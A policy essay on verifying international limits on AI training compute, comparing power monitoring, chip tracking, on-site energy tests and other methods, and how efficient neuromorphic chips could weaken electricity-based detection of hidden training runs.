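A hidden AI training run is more like a hidden enrichment plant than a Bitcoin mine. A bomb needs a fixed amount of enrichment, so better centrifuges shrink the plant required. Similarly, if a rule sets a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, a violator who wants to go just over it needs less power as hardware becomes more efficient. A 50-fold efficiency gain, like the one from diffusion to centrifuges, would cut the 90-day example run from 42 MW to less than 1 MW. The analogy is weaker for a state that wants to match the best models, because its target would keep rising.

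The comparison also assumes that the new technology can do the same job as the old one. Centrifuges were already enriching uranium before diffusion plants closed, but no one has trained a large language model on neuromorphic chips. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and particles of it can remain on surfaces long after an operator has removed the equipment. A training run leaves nothing comparable outside the computers, so AI verifiers would have fewer other ways to detect one if electricity use stopped being a useful signal.

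Bitcoin mining is a better guide to the uncertainty in an estimate, though AI computing would be harder to estimate. All miners compute the same function, so one number describes each machine's efficiency, whereas a neuromorphic chip's efficiency varies with the workload. Miners also have to make a profit, so the Cambridge researchers can exclude machines that are too inefficient to be profitable. A state with a secret AI program can ignore costs, but its inefficient machines would only make the verifier overestimate its computing. Machines more efficient than any known model cause a more serious error. The Cambridge researchers acknowledge that manufacturers may mine with new equipment before they sell it, in which case even the lower bound on Bitcoin's electricity use would be too high. With AI, a verifier who didn't know about such machines would underestimate a site's computing and could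 clear a site that had broken the rules.

Supply chains are the main reason to expect AI verifiers to do better than nuclear inspectors did. Khan's network spread centrifuge designs and parts to several countries, and Iran started with these and built thousands of machines. A stolen chip design is much less useful, because only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips in large numbers. A verifier could count chips as they left those factories. But IBM made NorthPole with an older manufacturing process, and if such chips became good enough for training, a state could have them made in many more places.

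## Which other detection methods weaken together with power monitoring?

When centrifuges made electricity a poor clue to uranium enrichment, inspectors relied on other evidence. An AI verifier could do the same, but several alternatives to power monitoring also depend on AI computing using a lot of power, so more efficient chips would weaken them too.

### Sorting the methods by what they measure

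Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement and group them by how much cooperation each requires from the suspected state. Five need no cooperation, three need access to buildings, and two need rules about how manufacturers design chips. The table sorts these and other proposed methods by what they measure.

| Method | What it measures | Effect of much more efficient chips |
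|---|---|---|
| Grid records and connection requests | Power | The same computing needs a smaller supply |
| Energy reports to regulators | Power | A site may fall below the reporting threshold |
| Substations and generators | Power | Operators size both to the load |
| Cooling units | Heat | Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so heat falls with power |
| Thermal images | Heat | The site gives off less heat to see |
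| Size of the site | Partly power | Outdoor equipment shrinks, though the halls may not |
| Training rhythm at a meter | Changes in power | The swings shrink and might disappear |
| Chip registries and location checks | Chips | The operator still needs the chips |
| Inspections of chip factories | Chips | Output doesn't depend on how much power the chips later use |
| Customs records | Goods | Chips still cross borders, unless the state makes its own |
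| Financial records | Payments | Servers and chips account for most of the cost |
| Inspections of data centers | Chips, code and records | Inspectors can still see the hardware, but may need power data to choose a site |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Chips still have to exchange data |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What people know | The staff still know what they are working on |
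| Intelligence work | Mixed | Human sources are unaffected, but espionage on the grid is not |

If an operator used more efficient chips, an analyst might find no large grid connection, no rows of generators and no cooling plant, and all three negative results would have the same cause.

Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can cover one another's weaknesses, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. That works only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose a verifier uses n power-based methods, each of which misses a share m of hidden sites, and there is a chance c that the operator has hardware efficient enough to defeat them all. If the methods are otherwise independent, then:

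chance that a site escapes = c + (1 − c) × m^n

If three power-based methods each miss 30% of sites, only 2.7% of sites escape all three when c, the share of sites that no power-based method can detect, is zero. When c is 20%, 22% escape. Adding a fourth power-based method of the same quality would lower this only to 21%. Adding a whistleblower program that missed 60% of sites would lower it to 13%, although the program is much weaker on its own.

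More efficient hardware could weaken financial monitoring much less than power monitoring. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the 42 MW of H100s in the 90-day example would cost about $1.6 billion, including the building. A tenfold gain in energy efficiency would cut the power draw by 90% but the payments by only about 30%, if the new hardware cost the same per unit of compute. Cheaper chips would also reduce the payments, and Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator can hide payments behind shell companies.

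Inspections of declared sites don't depend on power monitoring, because inspectors already know the addresses. For undeclared sites, Baker and colleagues expect verifiers to use satellite images and public information to help choose what to inspect. A site too small to attract attention might never be inspected.

### Tracking chips instead of data centers

One of Scher and Thiergart's three reasons for tracking chips is that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. AI chips don't look distinctive, and some H100s use air cooling, so their cooling equipment need not stand out. A state could even power hidden sites without the public grid, for example with naval reactors. The United States has at least 100 of these, each with an output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. If splitting a run across 20 such clusters cost 30% more than doing it in one place, a state could easily afford the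 difference. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that chips' performance per watt grows 1.6 times a year, faster than Epoch AI's estimates of 1.26 to 1.4 times. At 1.6 times a year, a tenfold gain would take about five years.

Their next reason is that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A rule that made states declare every medium or large data center would cover buildings that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would still be looking for AI chips, and most data centers would have none.

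They also point out that fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, so a verifier could count the chips where they are made. The verifier would first locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, then track new ones. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install security cameras to confirm that none were removed.

Chips could also report their own location. A verifier's server would send a chip a coded challenge, and the chip would answer using a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. An operator who extracted the key could fake the answer from somewhere else. For occasional inspections, Harack and colleagues mention a much simpler way to identify chips by sticking glitter on them and photographing the random pattern, which would be hard to copy.

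Chip tracking has weaknesses unrelated to energy. Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips that nobody tracked from the factory, and Baker and colleagues expect that verifiers could locate perhaps many of them, but not necessarily all. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can also evade customs checks by making chips at home or using older ones. Chips such as NorthPole, which are made with older processes, would be harder to trace because their makers don't need the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that Harack and colleagues suggest tracking to find the most advanced factories.

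The rules also have to cover the right chips. Scher and Thiergart use the US export-control definition, which depends on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, or whether the maker sells it for data centers. Neuromorphic chips could fall outside such limits because each one is slow. At its rated speed, a NorthPole card has about a tenth of the H100's "total processing performance", the speed measure in those controls, and a SpiNNaker2 chip has less than a four-hundredth. An operator can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, so a per-chip threshold would miss a large system that a site-wide threshold would catch. If the US limit of 12 million units of total processing performance per data center covered NorthPole, 25 of IBM's racks would reach it.

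Regulators could list neuromorphic chips by name, but they would have to update the list whenever a new design appeared. If they listed chips by design instead, a broad definition would also cover chips for cameras and hearing aids, though they could exempt small quantities, as Baker and colleagues suggest for AI chips in general.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that operators describe their declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that declared sites do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared sites exist. Each of their six layers is a set of methods that could cover all four tasks. Their proposals, which draw on 18 interviews with experts, concern the use of thousands of AI chips for months. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or remain untested.

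The *on-chip* layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip sign a record of the code and data it ran. Chips could also stop working without a regularly renewed licence, which would make a hidden cluster useless. Neuromorphic chips would fit into this layer only if their makers built in the same features, and chips without the licence requirement would work anywhere. The features may not be secure enough even on GPUs, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding the features to neuromorphic chips would be easier, because manufacturers have made far fewer of them and designers could still change the next generation.

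*Network taps* record a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, and the verifier compares that sample with what the declared work should produce. Complete coverage would require redesigning the hardware that links the chips. Taps could still work with neuromorphic systems. Each neuromorphic chip has little memory, so a large model needs many chips, and they send each other a lot of data. But the verifier would need new software to interpret spikes or other unfamiliar signals.

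*Analog sensors* measure power, temperature and other physical quantities outside the chips. The verifier uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips did, and re-runs random parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that the operator described it truthfully. This layer depends directly on energy per operation, so it would fail with neuromorphic chips until the verifier measured their efficiency. Counting the hours that chips are busy might not help either, since the Loihi 2 board in the pole-balancing test drew almost the same power when busy as when idle.

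The other three layers, *whistleblower programs*, *interviews* and *national intelligence activities*, don't depend on the type of chip. Large AI models take many people to develop. GPT-4's developers listed 287 contributors, Llama 3's listed 529 and Gemini's listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send staff to an office the verifier controls, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the visit. Employees could also check their employer's declarations there. A run on neuromorphic hardware would probably still need many people, including engineers who know the chips. But a state could limit the project to a small, carefully chosen group, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number of people it needs.

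Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the technical layers have a similar limit. The on-chip layer, network taps and analog sensors all focus on AI chips, so they would be less effective if violators could train models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, though people might still reveal the project.

### Measuring energy per task on site

At a declared data center, the verifier doesn't have to guess how efficient the hardware is. It can test the installed chips and use the results to convert later meter readings into work. Baker and colleagues describe the conversion with a formula that adds up the work done in each short interval:

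operations = sum of (power × operations per joule × length of interval)

Operations per joule can change with the type of work, the precision of the numbers, the chip's speed and even its temperature. For spiking chips, it would be simpler to count finished tasks, such as tokens written. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Identify the installed chips and put a sealed meter on the power supply of each server.
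2. Run known tasks on the chips, with the batch sizes and precision that the operator normally uses, and record the energy per task.
3. Repeat the tests for every kind of work the operator declares.
4. Divide the metered energy by the energy per task to find how much work the chips could have done.
5. Ask the operator to account for that much work, and re-run a random sample of it.
6. Test again after any change of hardware, software or model.

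IBM's figures for the NorthPole rack illustrate such a test. At the measured rate, one copy of the model uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day and writes about 890 million tokens. When conversations were twice as long, its output halved, so if the power stayed the same, 240 kilowatt-hours would produce only about 450 million tokens. An operator that served short conversations but claimed they were long could therefore hide half of its output.

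The error could be far larger on Loihi 2, which used 405 millijoules to write a token and 3.7 to read one. At those rates, one kilowatt-hour is enough to write about 9 million tokens or read about 970 million. The verifier can't tell from total energy use which the chip did, so it has to treat the results as a list of possibilities, and the operator must show outputs that match one of them.

Baker and colleagues point out that an operator with different kinds of server can hide work by misreporting which server did which task. Suppose server 1 can do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, while server 2 can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that server 1 did A and server 2 did B, for a total of 200 units. Each server actually did the task it is better at, so the site produced 400. A mix of GPUs and neuromorphic chips would allow the same trick, since each suits different work. The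 verifier could reject declarations that assign tasks to hardware so inefficiently.

This requires much more access than reading a meter at the fence. The verifier needs to know the chips, run programs on them, and install meters near the servers. It must also check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters' logs on site, with the operator watching, because sending the data out could expose secrets. For the verifier to test the operator's own models without seeing them, the two sides would need a small computing cluster that both trust.

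An operator also has a reason to make its chips look inefficient. If the chips used twice as much energy per task during the test as in normal use, the verifier would miss half the later work. A verifier could guard against this by buying the same chips and testing them elsewhere, but a state might be the only owner of chips it designed itself. The procedure also works only at declared sites, because a verifier can't test hardware at a hidden one.

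### Do present rules fit neuromorphic systems?

Kashif and colleagues argue that today's rules are designed for conventional AI. Compute thresholds treat higher FLOP as a sign of more capability and risk, but spiking chips skip much of the computation, and their work isn't counted in FLOP. Documentation rules are written for models whose weights stay fixed after training, but some neuromorphic chips keep changing them during use. Data rules are written for training that happens in a separate stage with a known dataset, but a chip that learns continuously may learn from whatever its sensors pick up. Kashif and colleagues add that export controls based on compute thresholds could miss these chips entirely.

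Their main numerical example is weaker than their argument. They report that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 on a model with 3 billion parameters, and present this as a gain that FLOP-based rules cannot capture. But the H100 handled one request at a time, at its full rated power of 700 watts, while 16 NorthPole cards handled 28 requests together using lower-precision numbers. Since NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks, each token takes roughly 6 billion operations on either machine, and the European Commission's guidelines count each operation the same whatever its precision. The energy saving therefore makes an outsider's estimate of compute from power use unreliable, but it doesn't change the developer's own count of operations.

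The point about changing weights applies to chips that can learn, such as Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, but not to NorthPole or Tianjic. The objection to using FLOP is strongest for spiking networks, where the amount of work depends on the input. But NeuroBench already counts additions and multiply-and-adds separately for these networks, so regulators could define an equivalent to FLOP.

The hardware is also far from the thresholds. Even the 66,000-chip system that SpiNNaker2's designers consider possible would need about 13 months at full speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kashif and colleagues themselves describe a young supply chain with small production runs and warn that local production and certification requirements would raise prices and slow the chips' spread. Their concern is more immediate for medical devices and vehicles than for the large training runs that electricity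 monitoring is meant to find, because a small chip that keeps learning could already matter in those products.

They propose two replacement measures. The first is energy per inference, which makers of small AI chips would publish for a standard task. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit on Loihi 2, against 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs with similar accuracy, a gap of 4,000 to 12,000 times. Applying that ratio to a data center would give a badly wrong estimate, because the task is far too small to keep a GPU busy. The figure would help only if makers measured it on large models under a realistic load.

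The other is the weight-change ratio, the number of weights that changed in a given period divided by the total. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a weight changes. A low, steady ratio would suggest that the model is only running, and a sudden rise would suggest that it is learning or that someone has tampered with it. This could help a verifier tell training from inference even when the power draw has no rhythm. But the flags come from the chip itself, so the verifier would have to trust the hardware, as with the built-in readings in Rahman and Tajdari's method.

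### Power monitoring as a cheap extra check

Some researchers still see a use for power data. Harack and colleagues would use it to check whether a state has declared all its data centers. Scher and Thiergart prefer monitoring chips, but they also recommend monitoring data center construction. They think monitoring data centers alone might be enough for domestic rules, where operators are less determined to cheat. A government can study satellite images and grid records without anyone's permission, and can begin before the chip-based technologies are ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor to existing chips would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five.

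The case is strongest while developers train large models on GPUs. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 26 MW on chips like those at Abilene, and nobody has shown that neuromorphic chips could do the same work. Baker and colleagues also argue that avoiding a weak check can expose a violator to a stronger one. Their example is an underwater data center, which satellites would miss but might require hiring one of the few companies with experience building them. Similarly, an operator who switched to neuromorphic chips to save power would have to order enormous numbers of them from a small industry, where the order would stand out.

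The argument doesn't help with small sites such as the 5,000-chip clusters, which ordinary GPU improvements will make harder to notice every year. An unexplained 50 MW load remains suspicious whatever chips are inside, but efficient hardware makes a low reading weaker evidence that a site is innocent. A verifier could therefore keep using power data to choose sites for a closer look, but stop using it to clear them once efficient chips that can train large models were on the market. Chip tracking would give warning of that change if the rules covered the new chips, though a state that made them in its own factories could go unnoticed.
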